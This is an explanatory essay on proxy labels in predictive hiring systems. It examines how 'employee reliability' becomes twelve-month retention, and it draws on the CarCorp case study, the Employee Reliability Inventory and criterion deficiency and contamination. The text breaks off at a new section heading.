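# Proxy targets in predictive systems: when a label such as "employee reliability" misses the quality it is meant to measure

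## How a predictive system gets its target

A predictive system is a computer program that estimates an unknown outcome for one person from the recorded outcomes of many others. Lenders use such programs to estimate who will repay a loan, courts to estimate which defendants will miss a hearing, and employers to estimate which applicants will do well. Most use supervised machine learning. The builders supply past cases and their outcomes, and an algorithm finds patterns in the cases that correlate with those outcomes.

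A program's label, or target variable, is the outcome it predicts. The person who commissions the system usually cares about a quality that isn't recorded, such as whether a worker is dependable or how badly a patient needs care. The builders therefore choose a recorded outcome to stand for that quality. The program predicts that outcome, and how well it identifies people with the quality depends on how strongly the two are correlated.

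### A call centre looks for reliable people

A company might hire several hundred call-centre agents a year and find that too many of them miss shifts or leave soon after training. Its head of recruitment might then ask for a system that identifies "reliable" applicants.

Real call centres have the same trouble with turnover. Xerox once ran a customer-service business with 54,000 agents and expected to replace 20,000 of them in one year, according to MIT Technology Review's *the machine readable workforce* (2013). Its head of recruiting said the business lost money on agents who stayed less than six months, because of training costs. Turnover is still high. ContactBabel's *Is Agent Attrition Costing You Millions Annually?* reports average turnover of 30 percent in the United States and 23 percent in Britain, and a survey in Enterprise Connect's *Contact Center Tech Keeps Improving. So Why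 do Agents Keep Leaving?* found that more than four in ten organisations lose over half their staff each year.

The builders start with the records of past employees, say, 2,000 agents who were all hired at least a year ago. For each agent they assemble features, the information the model will use to make its prediction. Xerox's supplier, the analytics firm Evolv, collected many. Alabama Public Radio (2013) reported that applicants filled in long questionnaires (one item asked whether "consistent" or "witty" described them better), took tests of pattern recognition and multitasking, and responded to a difficult customer call. Earlier experience in a call centre hardly mattered.

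Next, every record needs a label, and at this step the wish for reliable people turns into something else. A fitting procedure works by making a guess, comparing it with the right answer and adjusting. Without a definite answer in every row there is nothing to compare the guess with. "Reliable" is not in the file. Nobody wrote it down, and two supervisors might well disagree about the same agent. The payroll system, on the other hand, has a start date and an end date for everyone. So the builders enter 1 for each agent who was still employed after twelve months and 0 for each who had gone. A few invented rows show the result:

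| Agent | Multitasking test | Previous job | Distance from home | Still employed after twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Shop assistant | 4 km | 1 |
| B | 88 | Call centre | 19 km | 0 |
| C | 64 | None | 7 km | 1 |

Agent B may have been the most punctual person in the building. The row would look the same.

The procedure then finds weights for the features that bring the predictions as close as possible to the ones and zeros. Applying the same weights to a new applicant's answers gives a score. A score of 0.72 means an estimated 72 percent chance that this person would still be there in a year. The company then sets a cut-off. With 300 vacancies and 1,000 applicants, it might simply take the 300 with the highest scores. In the call centre, the column on the recruiter's screen may well be headed "reliability score". The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt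 and Narayanan, 2022) gives a simplified example of the same kind of system, with college grades and an interview score as features and performance reviews after two years as the label.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) gives an influential account of this translation in the context of data mining and American employment law. It separates the target variable, which is what the data miners are looking for, from the class labels, which divide the variable's possible values into mutually exclusive categories. In the call centre, the target variable is retention at twelve months and the class labels are "stayed" and "left". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, illustrates the difficulty by comparing hiring with spam filtering. People roughly agree on which e-mails are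 spam, so they can sort a set of messages and give it to the computer, but they have no such agreement about good employees. An employer could define a good employee as the one who sells most or the one who is never late, and the choice also affects which groups of applicants do well.

Barocas and Selbst (2015) and *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, prepared for the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, warn that data mining only estimates whatever the employer has defined as "good" and gives no objective assessment of it. Having to specify the target precisely does have a benefit. Barocas and colleagues point to research on housing assistance, where authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents and rarely made their reasons explicit. In a predictive system, the target is written down, so anyone who can see the specification can object to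 it.

### Constructs, labels and two kinds of error

Social scientists use the term "construct" for a quality they want to know about but cannot read directly from a record, such as dependability at work, creditworthiness or need for medical care. A proxy label stands for a construct without fully capturing it. Whether a column of data is a proxy label depends on its use. If the call centre only wanted to know how many training places to book next year, "still employed after twelve months" would be close to what it needed to measure. The column becomes a proxy label when the company uses it to measure reliability.

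*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) writes *Y*\* for the ideal target, which nobody can observe, and *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on for the recorded outcomes that might reasonably stand in for it. For the call centre, *Y*\* is dependability, *Y*₁ might be retention, *Y*₂ the attendance log and *Y*₃ a supervisor's rating. Builders commonly select one of these outcomes and treat it as if it were *Y*\*. The paper calls this practice brittle because the results can depend heavily on which outcome they select.

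A label can miss its construct at random or systematically. Suppose a payroll clerk now and then mistypes a leaving date. The slips fall on all sorts of agents, in both directions, and mostly they blur the picture. Now suppose that agents with long bus journeys tend to leave sooner, however dependable they are. The label then errs about the same kind of person in the same direction every time, and the fitting procedure has no means of telling that pattern from a real difference in dependability. More data help against the typing slips. Against the bus journeys they do nothing, except to estimate the wrong pattern more exactly. (Random error is not always harmless either: *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites work by Gruber and colleagues in which training on error-prone labels produced systematic bias even though the individual errors were unsystematic.)

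Errors in the label matter more than errors elsewhere in the data. Barocas and colleagues argue that bias in the target variable is guaranteed to bias the predictions relative to the construct, while bias in another attribute may not. If the multitasking test is poor, its scores will not track the label well, and the fitting procedure will give them little weight. Nothing in the data corrects a poor label in this way, because the procedure weights everything else by how well it predicts that label.

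A proxy label can be confused with a proxy feature, which is a feature that carries information about membership of a group. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors of turnover. It also knew that American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so that distance could reveal race, and it left the feature out, as Barocas and Selbst told the agency. Removing this proxy feature did not change the label. The tool still estimated turnover, so an employer who read its output as a measure of dependability was still relying on a proxy label. An audit that checks each feature can still pass a system whose label is badly wrong.

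The word "reliability" causes the other mix-up. Psychologists call a test reliable if a person who takes it again gets much the same score. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable in this sense, and so might be a retention model that gives an applicant a score of 0.72 on both Monday and Friday. It is safer to call this property "consistency" and to use "reliability" for whether an employee turns up for shifts.

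### How one company chose its targets

The call-centre builders replaced "reliable" with "stayed twelve months" in one step. Real projects tend to take several steps, and Passi and Barocas (2019) followed one such project in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. Between June and November 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, which they call DataVector. The fieldwork produced more than fifty interviews and four hundred pages of notes.

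"CarCorp", a DataVector subsidiary, collected details of people who wanted a car loan but had bad credit or little credit history. It sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. The project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

Business staff at CarCorp disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They could all agree that a good lead brought the dealer business, so quality was defined as financeability, meaning how likely the dealer was to be able to finance the person. Since each dealer had its own approval process, the task became matching each lead to the dealer most likely to approve the person. The data scientists needed past dealer decisions to do this. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but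 few dealers had ever told it whom they approved, and they had little reason to start. The data scientists declared the matching task impossible without such data and advised the company to invest in collecting them.

Meanwhile, the two teams looked for a target in the existing files. Dealers' approvals depended heavily on credit scores, which CarCorp had for about a tenth of its leads, though only as ranges. The teams considered using a model to predict the range for the other leads. However, the companies supplying the ranges divided them differently, one using 476 to 525 where another used 451 to 500, and overlapping ranges cannot serve as class labels. The business analysts then suggested using a single threshold of 500, because market research and some trade lore indicated that a score above it greatly improved the chance of approval. A good lead was therefore redefined as one with a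 credit score above 500.

This target failed too. Many records fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cutoff, and the best model did slightly better than a coin flip. Adding free tax statistics by postal area did not improve the results. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but could not tell whether the data would help without buying them first, and decided against it. The project stopped two months later.

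Passi and Barocas describe the result as a chain of proxies, in which a credit score stood for a dealer's decision, the decision stood for financeability, and financeability stood for lead quality. Each link was sensible enough when somebody proposed it, but the practical meaning of the target changed. Under the matching version, nearly every applicant had some chance of reaching a dealer. Under the cut-off, a person with a score of 480 would have reached none, even if dealers had financed such people before. The teams did not debate this change. When a business analyst later explained the failure, he spoke of how hard it was to tell one low credit score from another and did not mention lead quality.

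CarCorp dropped dealer decisions as a target because the data were missing, and the credit-score threshold because the model could not predict it. It never dropped a target for misrepresenting lead quality. Data on retention at a call centre would be easy to get, since payroll has it for every past employee. If the model also predicted retention tolerably well, nothing in a process like CarCorp's would prompt anyone to ask whether it measured reliability. Barocas and colleagues call such a choice a "target of convenience".

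CarCorp is a single project, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in others at the same company. Interviews in *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) suggest a similar pattern elsewhere. The study covered fifteen data scientists in education and health care, recruited through the researchers' own professional networks. The interviewees weighed validity (whether the target captures the intended concept) against predictive performance, simplicity, cost and ease of transfer to other sites, and were most willing to compromise on validity. Several set strict minimums for predictive performance. One would proceed only if the model reached 0.7 on a standard measure of ranking ability, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another, modelling complications of diabetes, found heart problems hard to predict and instead predicted a measure of kidney function, which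 was closely related to the features already available.

The participants did take some care in choosing targets. One wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new students, a quality similar to employee reliability, and used the difference between their school grades and the grades predicted from their test scores. While teaching a first-year class, this participant noticed that students with low predicted work ethic were more willing than others to copy homework, which is some evidence for the measure from outside the data. Companies also sometimes reject targets. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on checking proxy outcomes at Meta, reports two applications in which every candidate failed and the company used none.

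### What a test set can check

Most builders test their models, usually by splitting one dataset in two. The call centre fits its model on 1,600 of the 2,000 records, then compares the model's predictions for the other 400 with what happened. If 320 are right, the accuracy is 80 percent. This test guards well against patterns that appeared in the 1,600 only by coincidence.

But the model's accuracy is also measured against the payroll column. Suppose two call centres each have 400 agents, of whom 240 stayed. In one, 216 of those 240 are dependable, and in the other only 120 are; the rest stayed because no one else would hire them. The two payroll files could still be identical, and accuracy would be 80 percent at both centres, because the calculation doesn't include dependability. Raising accuracy to 95 percent would not help, because the model's predictions would only match the payroll file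 more often, including for agents whose dependability the file reflects poorly.

Passi and Barocas conclude that when the same process has mislabelled both the training data and the test data, there is "simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives examples from outside hiring, such as evaluators counting re-arrests to test criminal-justice tools that forecast new crimes. To learn whether its score finds reliable people, the call centre would first have to decide what it meant by "reliable", then use that definition to make a second record of the same agents in some other way.

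## What "employee reliability" has been taken to mean

Psychologists who design hiring tests have been trying to define the reliable employee since at least the 1980s. In 1989, the American personality psychologists Joyce Hogan and Robert Hogan argued that tests that screened only for theft missed much of the problem. An unreliable worker might also abuse alcohol or drugs, defy supervisors, miss work, file repeated grievances, fake an injury to claim compensation, throw tantrums or quietly obstruct colleagues. The Hogans treated all of this as one construct, "organizational delinquency", and built a personality scale to measure it.

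If they are right, an employer can learn about one kind of misbehaviour from another. For example, an agent who skips shifts would also be more likely to steal headsets. This claim about how people behave could be false.

### One inventory, eight pairs of groups

The Employee Reliability Inventory is an American hiring questionnaire, first copyrighted in 1986, in which applicants mark 81 statements true or false. Its developer, Borofsky (2004), sorts unreliable and unproductive behaviour into three kinds in *User's Manual for the Employee Reliability Inventory*. "Production deviance" includes unauthorised absence and coming to work drunk, and "property deviance" includes theft and vandalism. "Unplanned and uncontrolled turnover" covers both people the employer soon fires and people who drift from job to job, so leaving a job early counts as unreliability by definition.

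Borofsky built the inventory much as the builders at the call centre would build their model. The first step was to find people who had already shown the behaviour in question and others who had not. Both groups responded to more than 500 statements. Discriminant function analysis, a statistical procedure, then picked out the statements that best separated the groups and gave each one a weight. Group membership is the label, and the answers are the features.

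The first version had a single scale for general reliability. Its "unreliable" group included patients who had just entered a private hospital for alcohol or drug treatment after their habit had made them unable to do their jobs. The rest of the group were defendants in a municipal court, who filled in the questionnaire immediately after the judge had found them guilty of theft. The "reliable" group reported no such history. The scale put 94 percent of the 117 people in the right group.

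Borofsky later replaced this scale with seven narrower ones, each with its own pair of groups. For three of them, the comparison group consisted of job applicants who held a Top Secret security clearance and had therefore passed a full background investigation. Borofsky also cross-validated every scale by testing it on a second sample with the weights unchanged, and the table gives the results of that second test. Its last column shows how many people one would classify correctly by ignoring the questionnaire and putting everyone in the larger group.

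| Scale | Low group | High group | People | Correct | Correct if all go in the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability (dropped) | Substance-use patients and people just convicted of theft | No such history | 77 | 90% | 51% |
| Freedom from disrupted performance (A) | Substance-use patients | Top Secret clearance | 44 | 84% | 66% |
| Courtesy (C) | Hotel staff with the poorest ratings for courtesy | Hotel staff with the best ratings | 16 | 75% | 88% |
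| Emotional maturity (E) | Hospital patients with "maladaptive" traits | Top Secret clearance | 31 | 84% | 55% |
| Conscientiousness (F) | Fired within 30 days | Still there after 30 days | 102 | 84% | 91% |
| Trustworthiness (H) | People just convicted of theft | Top Secret clearance | 29 | 90% | 66% |
| Long-term job commitment (Q) | Quit within 30 days | Still there after 30 days | 83 | 76% | 80% |
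| Safety (S) | Accident costing over $300 in the first four months | No such accident | 26 | 85% | 81% |

The Q scale is the measure most similar to the call centre's label. Of the 83 people in its second sample, 17 had quit within 30 days and 66 had stayed. The scale classified 63 of them correctly, or 76 percent. Predicting that everyone would stay would have been correct for 66, or 80 percent. The conscientiousness and courtesy scales were also less accurate than this base rate, and the safety scale exceeded it by only one person.

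The Q scale may still be useful. Predicting that everyone will stay is accurate, but it doesn't show an employer which applicants are riskier. Very different scales could produce the same 63 correct answers. If the scale flagged 8 of the 17 quitters and, wrongly, 11 of the 66 stayers, then 42 percent of the flagged people quit, against 14 percent of the rest, and a recruiter could make good use of that. If it instead flagged only three people, all of them stayers, it would also be correct 63 times but would be useless. Borofsky gives only the total, so we can't tell from the 76 percent which of these is closer to the truth.

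Other evidence suggests that the Q scale ranks people somewhat better than chance. The *Employee Reliability Inventory Technical Manual*, from Psychometrics, the test's Canadian distributor, summarises a study of 78 security officers whose employer did not use the scores in hiring them. Officers with better Q scores worked more days. Borofsky and a co-author estimated that using the scale would have cut the share of new hires that departments lost within 60 days from 23 to 13 percent. The estimate comes from the test's developer and the sample is small, but the design is sensible.

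The last two columns of the table show that the scales that clearly beat the base rate are the ones whose low group answered in a hospital or a courthouse while the high group, in the second sample, answered as job applicants. In the other four, everyone took the questionnaire while applying for a job, and the advantage nearly disappears. The first kind of comparison may simply involve more extreme people, who are easier to tell apart. Another possibility is that some of the chosen statements separate patients from applicants and have little to do with reliability, since a patient on the day of admission has no job at stake and little reason to look good. The data can't distinguish the two explanations.

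In the first sample, the safety scale classified all 59 people correctly using weights on 48 statements, a number implied by the manual's test statistics. With that many weights and so few people, a procedure can separate almost any two groups, even two chosen at random. The fall to 85 percent accuracy in new people is therefore expected.

### Whether reliability is just what the label records

Borofsky says the people in these groups were "operationally defined" as reliable or unreliable. Researchers often use the phrase to explain how they sorted people for a study, and Borofsky may mean nothing more by it. Taken literally, though, it leads to operationalism, a view the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in the 1920s, which holds that a concept means no more than the operations that measure it. On this view, length is whatever one gets by measuring with a ruler, and reliability is whatever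 is recorded in the data column. The builders at the call centre could not then have chosen the wrong label, because reliability would mean "still employed after twelve months".

An operational definition avoids disputes between supervisors and lets outsiders check exactly what the developers did, which made the table above possible. A company may also define words as it likes, and the definition does no harm if everyone who reads the score remembers that "reliable" means "stayed more than 30 days".

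But the inventory then contains many different reliabilities. An applicant with a Top Secret clearance who starts a job and quits in the second week is reliable by the definition behind the trustworthiness scale and unreliable by the definition behind the Q scale. A strict operationalist will reply that this is no contradiction, since the word has two meanings, and that two words would be clearer. That reply is consistent, but a manager who buys a reliability score wants to conclude something from it, for instance that the applicant can be left alone with the till. Defining reliability as 30 days' employment doesn't support that conclusion without evidence that people who stay in a job also tend to be honest.

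Borofsky's own revisions are also hard to reconcile with operationalism. Borofsky explains that seven narrower scales replaced the overall one because of a better understanding of what causes unreliable behaviour. If membership of the first groups had defined reliability, there would have been nothing left to understand better. One can improve a definition only by comparing it with something else, in this case a broader idea of reliability than the patients and the convicted defendants provided.

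Borofsky describes the A scale as estimating whether inattention, lateness, unauthorised absence or unfinished assignments will disrupt someone's work, and stresses that it doesn't assess how much a person drinks or takes drugs. Yet its low group consisted entirely of people in treatment for alcohol or drug use. The scale has also had three names, which describe rather different qualities. Psychometrics now calls it "Self-Discipline", but its summaries of early studies still use "Freedom From Disruptive Substance Use". Borofsky's manual calls it "Freedom From Disrupted Job Performance".

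Construct validation means gathering evidence that a test measures the concept it is named for. Borofsky sets it aside as the preferred method for the whole inventory because the inventory predicts behaviour directly and doesn't need concepts such as self-esteem. That is reasonable for the Q scale, at least over the first month, because the developers recorded who quit and the scale predicts who will quit. But the A scale needs an idea such as poor self-control to connect "answers like a patient on an addiction ward" to "will be late for work", and that idea is a construct. Borofsky does concede that a factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, found psychological constructs underneath every scale.

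### One trait or several

Even if reliability is more than the label, it could be a single trait. The choice of label would then matter less, because any behaviour that expressed the trait would give some information about the other behaviours that expressed it. Borofsky calls this the "bad apple" view and rejects it in favour of a "multifactorial" one, in which different people are unreliable for different reasons, so an employer who tests for one cause will miss the others. For example, an applicant may have the right temperament for the job but also a drinking problem, or be honest but unable to get on with colleagues.

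Borofsky's main evidence is a table of correlations between the seven scales among 60,670 job applicants. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other. The largest, between the A scale and trustworthiness, is 0.41. The Q scale has the weakest correlations with the other six, ranging from 0.05 to 0.17 ignoring signs. With a correlation of 0.17, if the scores follow a bell curve, about 55 in 100 people in the top half on one scale will also be in the top half on the other, compared with 50 by chance.

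Borofsky explains in a footnote that some relationships with the Q and E scales look negative only because of how the procedure assigned its weights, and that they are really positive. Psychometrics explains more fully that these two scales run in the opposite direction from the other five, so the sign of any correlation involving one of them should be reversed. This makes the negative figures for courtesy and safety positive, as Borofsky wants, but it also makes three positive figures negative. Applicants who look likely to stay then look very slightly less self-disciplined, conscientious and trustworthy. These effects are at most 0.10, too small to build a theory on, but they don't support the idea that staying and dependability are the same thing.

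Borofsky's table is weaker evidence against the bad apple than it looks, because all of these figures describe questionnaire scores, which can be weakly correlated even when the behaviours are strongly correlated. Suppose that early quitting and misconduct correlate at 0.6, and that each scale correlates at 0.5 with the behaviour it predicts. If nothing else connects the two scales, their scores will correlate at only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. The seven scales also draw on the same 81 statements, and many statements must count towards more than one scale, which could raise or lower the correlations.

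It is better to judge reliability by what employees do. *A meta-analysis of the interrelationships between employee lateness, absenteeism, and turnover* (Berry, Lelchook and Clark, 2012) pooled earlier studies of voluntary lateness, absence and quitting, which some theorists see as ways of withdrawing from a job one dislikes. After corrections for measurement error, lateness and absence correlated at 0.26, absence and quitting at 0.25, and lateness and quitting at 0.01. Researchers who decided that two behaviours belonged to one construct had typically found correlations above 0.6. Berry and colleagues conclude that the three behaviours don't reflect a single construct. Their results fit best with a progression in which lateness moderately predicts absence and absence moderately predicts quitting.

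The figure of 0.01 means that the call centre can learn almost nothing from a record of who left about who used to arrive on time. It can learn a little from that record about who missed shifts.

Integrity tests, which employers use to screen for dishonesty and rule-breaking, show a similar pattern. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, combined 104 studies and found that the tests correlated at 0.32 with counterproductive behaviour but at only 0.09 with turnover. If one trait caused both, a test that measured it should predict turnover better than this. However, part of the gap comes from how researchers measured counterproductive behaviour. The correlation was 0.42 when workers reported their own behaviour and 0.15 when the evidence came from employee records, which is fairly close to the turnover figure. Ones, Viswesvaran and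 Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, objected that the review used only part of the available evidence.

Different kinds of misconduct are more closely related, though still loosely. *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 700 American workers on how often they had done things in eleven categories, from theft to sloppy work. The correlations between categories ranged from 0.13 to 0.62, with a median of 0.32, and the strongest was between theft and destroying property. The personality traits that best predicted each category also differed. Attention-seeking was the best predictor of theft, while covert defiance was the best predictor of poor attendance, although low self-discipline ranked among the top three for both. Personality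 explained only 8 to 16 percent of the variation in each category. The results fit a family of behaviours better than a single delinquent disposition, which is notable because most of the researchers work for the test company that carries the Hogans' name.

The most recent large review, *Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026), takes a middle position. According to its abstract, it draws on more than 850,000 participants, sorts 62 variables by the personality patterns that go with them, and finds two broad clusters that divide into four. In *The Personality Patterns That Predict Counterproductive Behavior*, a summary for managers, lead researcher Wilmot (2026) calls the four types "drifters, escapists, rule breakers, and bullies". On this account, some people tend to behave badly wherever they go, but an employer who knows that someone is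 a bully can't infer that the same person will also be a drifter.

The review classes turnover as only "adjacent" to counterproductive behaviour. Wilmot, Ones and Wiernik, in *Supplemental Material for Clusters of General Counterproductive Behavior and Associated Personality Profiles*, checked their categories by asking lay people to judge each variable. Of the 102 who judged absence from work, 72 percent called it maladaptive. Of the 113 who judged voluntary turnover, 24 percent called it maladaptive, 52 percent said it depended on the circumstances and 14 percent called it adaptive. Most people, then, don't regard quitting as a failing without knowing why someone quit, and the reason may have little to do with the worker's character.

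Some findings suggest that the Q scale, which was designed to predict quitting, also picks up something about dependability. Psychometrics summarises a study by Borofsky and two colleagues at a retail chain with about 2,700 employees. Workers with poorer Q scores were more likely to arrive late or stay away without permission, and their supervisors rated them lower. However, the summary gives no effect sizes, and store managers had seen the scores when they hired these people. In another sample, 908 applicants took both the inventory and a separate personality test with a scale for dependability. Psychometrics reports that dependable people are more likely to stay in their role, but this is based on a correlation of 0.15 between dependability and the Q score, and the comparison did not track how long anyone actually stayed.

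On balance, the evidence fits Borofsky's view of misconduct better than the single-trait view. It gives less support for putting turnover on the same list. The clear similarity between absence, theft, accidents and early departure is that each costs the employer money, and Borofsky introduces turnover by describing the disruption and training costs it causes. Those are good reasons to want less turnover, but the word "unreliable" makes it easy to mistake a cost to the employer for a quality of the worker.

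An employer may still combine unlike measures into one index. Berry and colleagues accept that such measures needn't always correlate highly, much as a price index combines bread and rent. A call centre could score reliability by taking points off for each missed shift, each late start and leaving the job early, but it would have to choose the weights. Suppose one agent never misses a shift and leaves after ten months, while another misses a shift every fortnight and stays two years. Which of them is more reliable depends on how many missed shifts the centre treats as equal to leaving early, and correlations between the measures can't determine that number. If the centre instead trains a model to predict twelve-month retention, its measure of reliability gives missed shifts no weight.

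## What retention leaves out and what it lets in

Personnel psychologists call the outcome they use to judge a hiring test its criterion. The call centre's twelve-month column would be one. Good criteria are hard to find, a difficulty known as the "criterion problem". Austin and Villanova (1992), reviewing work since 1917 in *The Criterion Problem*, note that most of the field's pioneers addressed it. They also describe a shift from "brute prediction", in which psychologists mainly asked whether a test predicted the criterion, to asking whether the criterion itself could be trusted.

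The problem became urgent in the Second World War, when psychologists in the US Army Air Forces had to select men to train as pilots, navigators and bombardiers. *Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947), which summarised their work, called the final goal of selection the "ultimate criterion". For a bombardier, it might be dropping every bomb in combat as precisely as possible on the target. The psychologists could hardly ever use it, because combat records were incomplete and arrived long after the men had taken the tests. Instead, they used intermediate criteria, such as a supervisor's rating in advanced training, and immediate ones, such as whether a man passed primary flight training. Thorndike thought people had to choose the ultimate criterion by reasoning about what the job is for, sometimes after "prolonged and agonizing soul-searching", because no data could determine what it should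 be.

For the call centre, the ultimate criterion might be whether an agent turns up on time, takes care with callers, is honest about money and keeps promises. Still being on the payroll after a year is at best an intermediate criterion. It is appealing because the data already exist, but the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003) advises employers not to choose a criterion for convenience.

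### Deficiency and contamination

Brogden and Taylor's *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950) classified the faults a criterion can have, and psychologists still commonly use two of its terms. Deficiency is the part of the construct that the criterion leaves out, and contamination is the part of the criterion that comes from causes outside the construct. If you draw dependability and retention as two overlapping circles, deficiency is the part of the dependability circle outside the overlap, and contamination is the part of the retention circle outside it.

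Retention is a deficient measure of reliability because someone can stay and still be unreliable. An agent might stay for a year while coming in late twice a week, rushing callers off the line, pocketing gift vouchers meant for customers and never ringing back after promising to. Unless the centre dismisses people for these things, the retention column need not reflect punctuality, care, honesty or keeping promises.

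Retention is also heavily contaminated as a measure, because people leave for reasons unrelated to how dependable they are. A nearby warehouse might pay a pound an hour more, or the bus route might change. An agent might need to care for a parent or have a back injury. A manager might shout at people, or the company might close the night shift. Local vacancies matter too, since a bored agent may leave within a month when there are plenty of other jobs but stay for years when there are none.

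SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching guide from the American society for industrial and organisational psychology, lists two more faults from the 1950 classification. Scale unit bias means that equal steps in the criterion don't represent equal amounts of anything. This fault is severe in a yes-or-no column. An agent who leaves on day three gets the same 0 as one who leaves in month eleven, while two agents who leave a week apart get opposite labels if the anniversary falls between their departures. The other fault, distortion, is combining several elements with the wrong weights, so it affects an index of reliability more than a single column.

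Whether a cause of leaving counts as contamination depends on the quality being measured. Bingham and Freyd (1926), in *Procedures in employment psychology*, suggested length of service as a criterion for firms that could find capable workers but spent too much on training their replacements. They said it measured a certain stability of temperament, or contentment in that kind of work, as well as the ability to do it. If an agent quits because the calls are miserable, the departure is good evidence about contentment but contaminates a measure of dependability.

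### How a successful prediction can be worthless

Thorndike worried less about random error in a criterion than about systematic but irrelevant influences on it, because a test can predict those influences. For example, if grades in gunnery school depended partly on reading, a vocabulary test might predict the grades quite well but be useless for finding good combat gunners.

A feature can predict how long agents stay without predicting how dependable they are. Suppose dependability accounts for 36 percent of the variation in length of stay, outside circumstances account for the other 64 percent, and the two are unrelated. Length of stay then correlates with dependability at 0.6, the square root of 0.36, and with circumstances at 0.8. A feature that correlates at 0.5 with circumstances and at 0 with dependability, such as how few other jobs there are near the applicant's home, will correlate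 with length of stay at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes a correlation of that size between a test and a criterion as nothing unusual, so the builders would probably be pleased with the feature, even though it identifies dependable people no better than chance.

The National Research Council, citing Brogden and Taylor, concludes that contamination generally does the most harm when the outside causes correlate with the features, and deficiency when the missing part of the construct does.

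Its data on Marine Corps riflemen illustrate the rule for deficiency. The Marines took hands-on tests of many parts of the job, and the report compares their results with the aptitude score used to assign recruits to the infantry. The aptitude score correlated at 0.51 with land navigation but only 0.13 with live rifle fire. Shooting scores were less consistent from one test to the next, which lowers their correlations, but after a standard correction for this the figures are still about 0.60 and 0.19. Leaving shooting out of the criterion would therefore overstate how well the aptitude score predicts job performance, and leaving out navigation would understate it.

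A call centre could make the same mistake with a questionnaire about keeping appointments. The answers might predict punctuality well, but if punctuality hardly affects who stays, a model trained on retention would give them almost no weight, and the builders might drop the questionnaire as uninformative.

### Pay, layoffs and a weak economy

The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1992 that New England Book Components, a Massachusetts printing firm, had to replace 56 percent of its employees in 1989. Its new human resources director, Thomas McNamara, trained managers to interview better and to look for punctuality and dependability, and turnover fell to 25 percent in the first year. The firm then adopted the Employee Reliability Inventory and made it compulsory for applicants by the end of 1990. In 1991 turnover was 8 percent.

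McNamara credited the test but added that the regional economy was faltering and "people couldn't afford to leave." The figures don't show how much each contributed, but they suggest that the test played a limited part in the final fall. If the workforce stayed about the same size, a turnover of 8 percent meant hiring only about eight people for every hundred jobs in 1991, so most of those who stayed that year had probably been hired before the test became compulsory. Injuries that led to lost working time also fell, from 20 in 1989 to 13 in 1991. Injury counts are closer to dependability than turnover is. The drop may reflect safer hires, since the firm used the test to decide what to ask former employers, but it could equally reflect a workforce with fewer beginners.

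If a retention model were trained on that firm's records, many people hired in 1989 would be labeled 0 and most people hired in 1991 would be labeled 1. Any feature that happened to differ between the two years, such as the wording of a form or the school the firm recruited from, could then look like a sign of reliability.

Pay affects retention unevenly. Trevor, Gerhart and Boudreau (1997), in *Voluntary Turnover and Job Performance*, followed 5,143 salaried employees hired by one petroleum company between 1983 and 1988. People whose pay grew faster were less likely to quit, and the effect was largest for those with the best ratings. The estimates imply that an extra $1,000 of pay growth a year went with a 71 percent lower rate of quitting among top-rated staff and a 23 percent lower rate among the lowest-rated. A company that gives small raises will therefore record more of its best people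 as leavers than one that gives large raises. Promotion had the opposite effect. Between two people with the same pay growth, the one with an additional promotion each year was about 50 percent more likely to leave. This effect was concentrated among people with poor ratings, for whom a new job title may have been the strongest credential they could show other employers.

Employers have long tried to remove the contamination. In the 1920s the Scovill Manufacturing Company tested applicants for factory work and counted a worker as unsuccessful if they left within six months for any reason other than layoff, death or an illness unconnected with the job. Bingham and Freyd approved of the rule and held that research on stability should exclude anyone who left for reasons beyond their control.

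Layoffs and deaths are easy to identify, but the other cases on the list are harder. It isn't obvious whether an agent who resigns because the nursery has closed, or because the wage no longer covers the rent, has left for a reason within their control. The rule also depends on agents giving their real reasons, and one who leaves because of the manager but needs a reference may well write "family reasons". An early-1950s survey of the literature on criteria, which the Army Research Institute later released, records the objections that retention depends on business conditions and that reasons for leaving are vague, contradictory and hard to obtain.

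### Quits and dismissals

A payroll end date does not show whether the worker resigned or the employer ended the job. Researchers call the first voluntary turnover and the second involuntary turnover. In the company that Trevor and colleagues studied, 1,188 people had resigned by the start of 1990 and another 320 had left involuntarily, so about one departure in five was the employer's decision.

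A 0 is about the best evidence of unreliability the column can contain when the centre dismissed the agent for missing six shifts, but it is no evidence at all when the centre laid off the whole team. Resignations are mixed evidence. Trevor and colleagues cite the management scholar Ellen Jackofsky, who argued that some poor performers leave because they face, or think they face, action by the employer. An agent who resigns the day before a disciplinary hearing gets the same 0 as one who leaves to train as a nurse.

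Trevor and colleagues point out that a company can gain when a poor performer leaves, if replacements are cheap and likely to be better. The twelve-month label counts that departure as a failure, but would have counted the same person as a success if they had stayed the full twelve months.

### Whether the better workers stay

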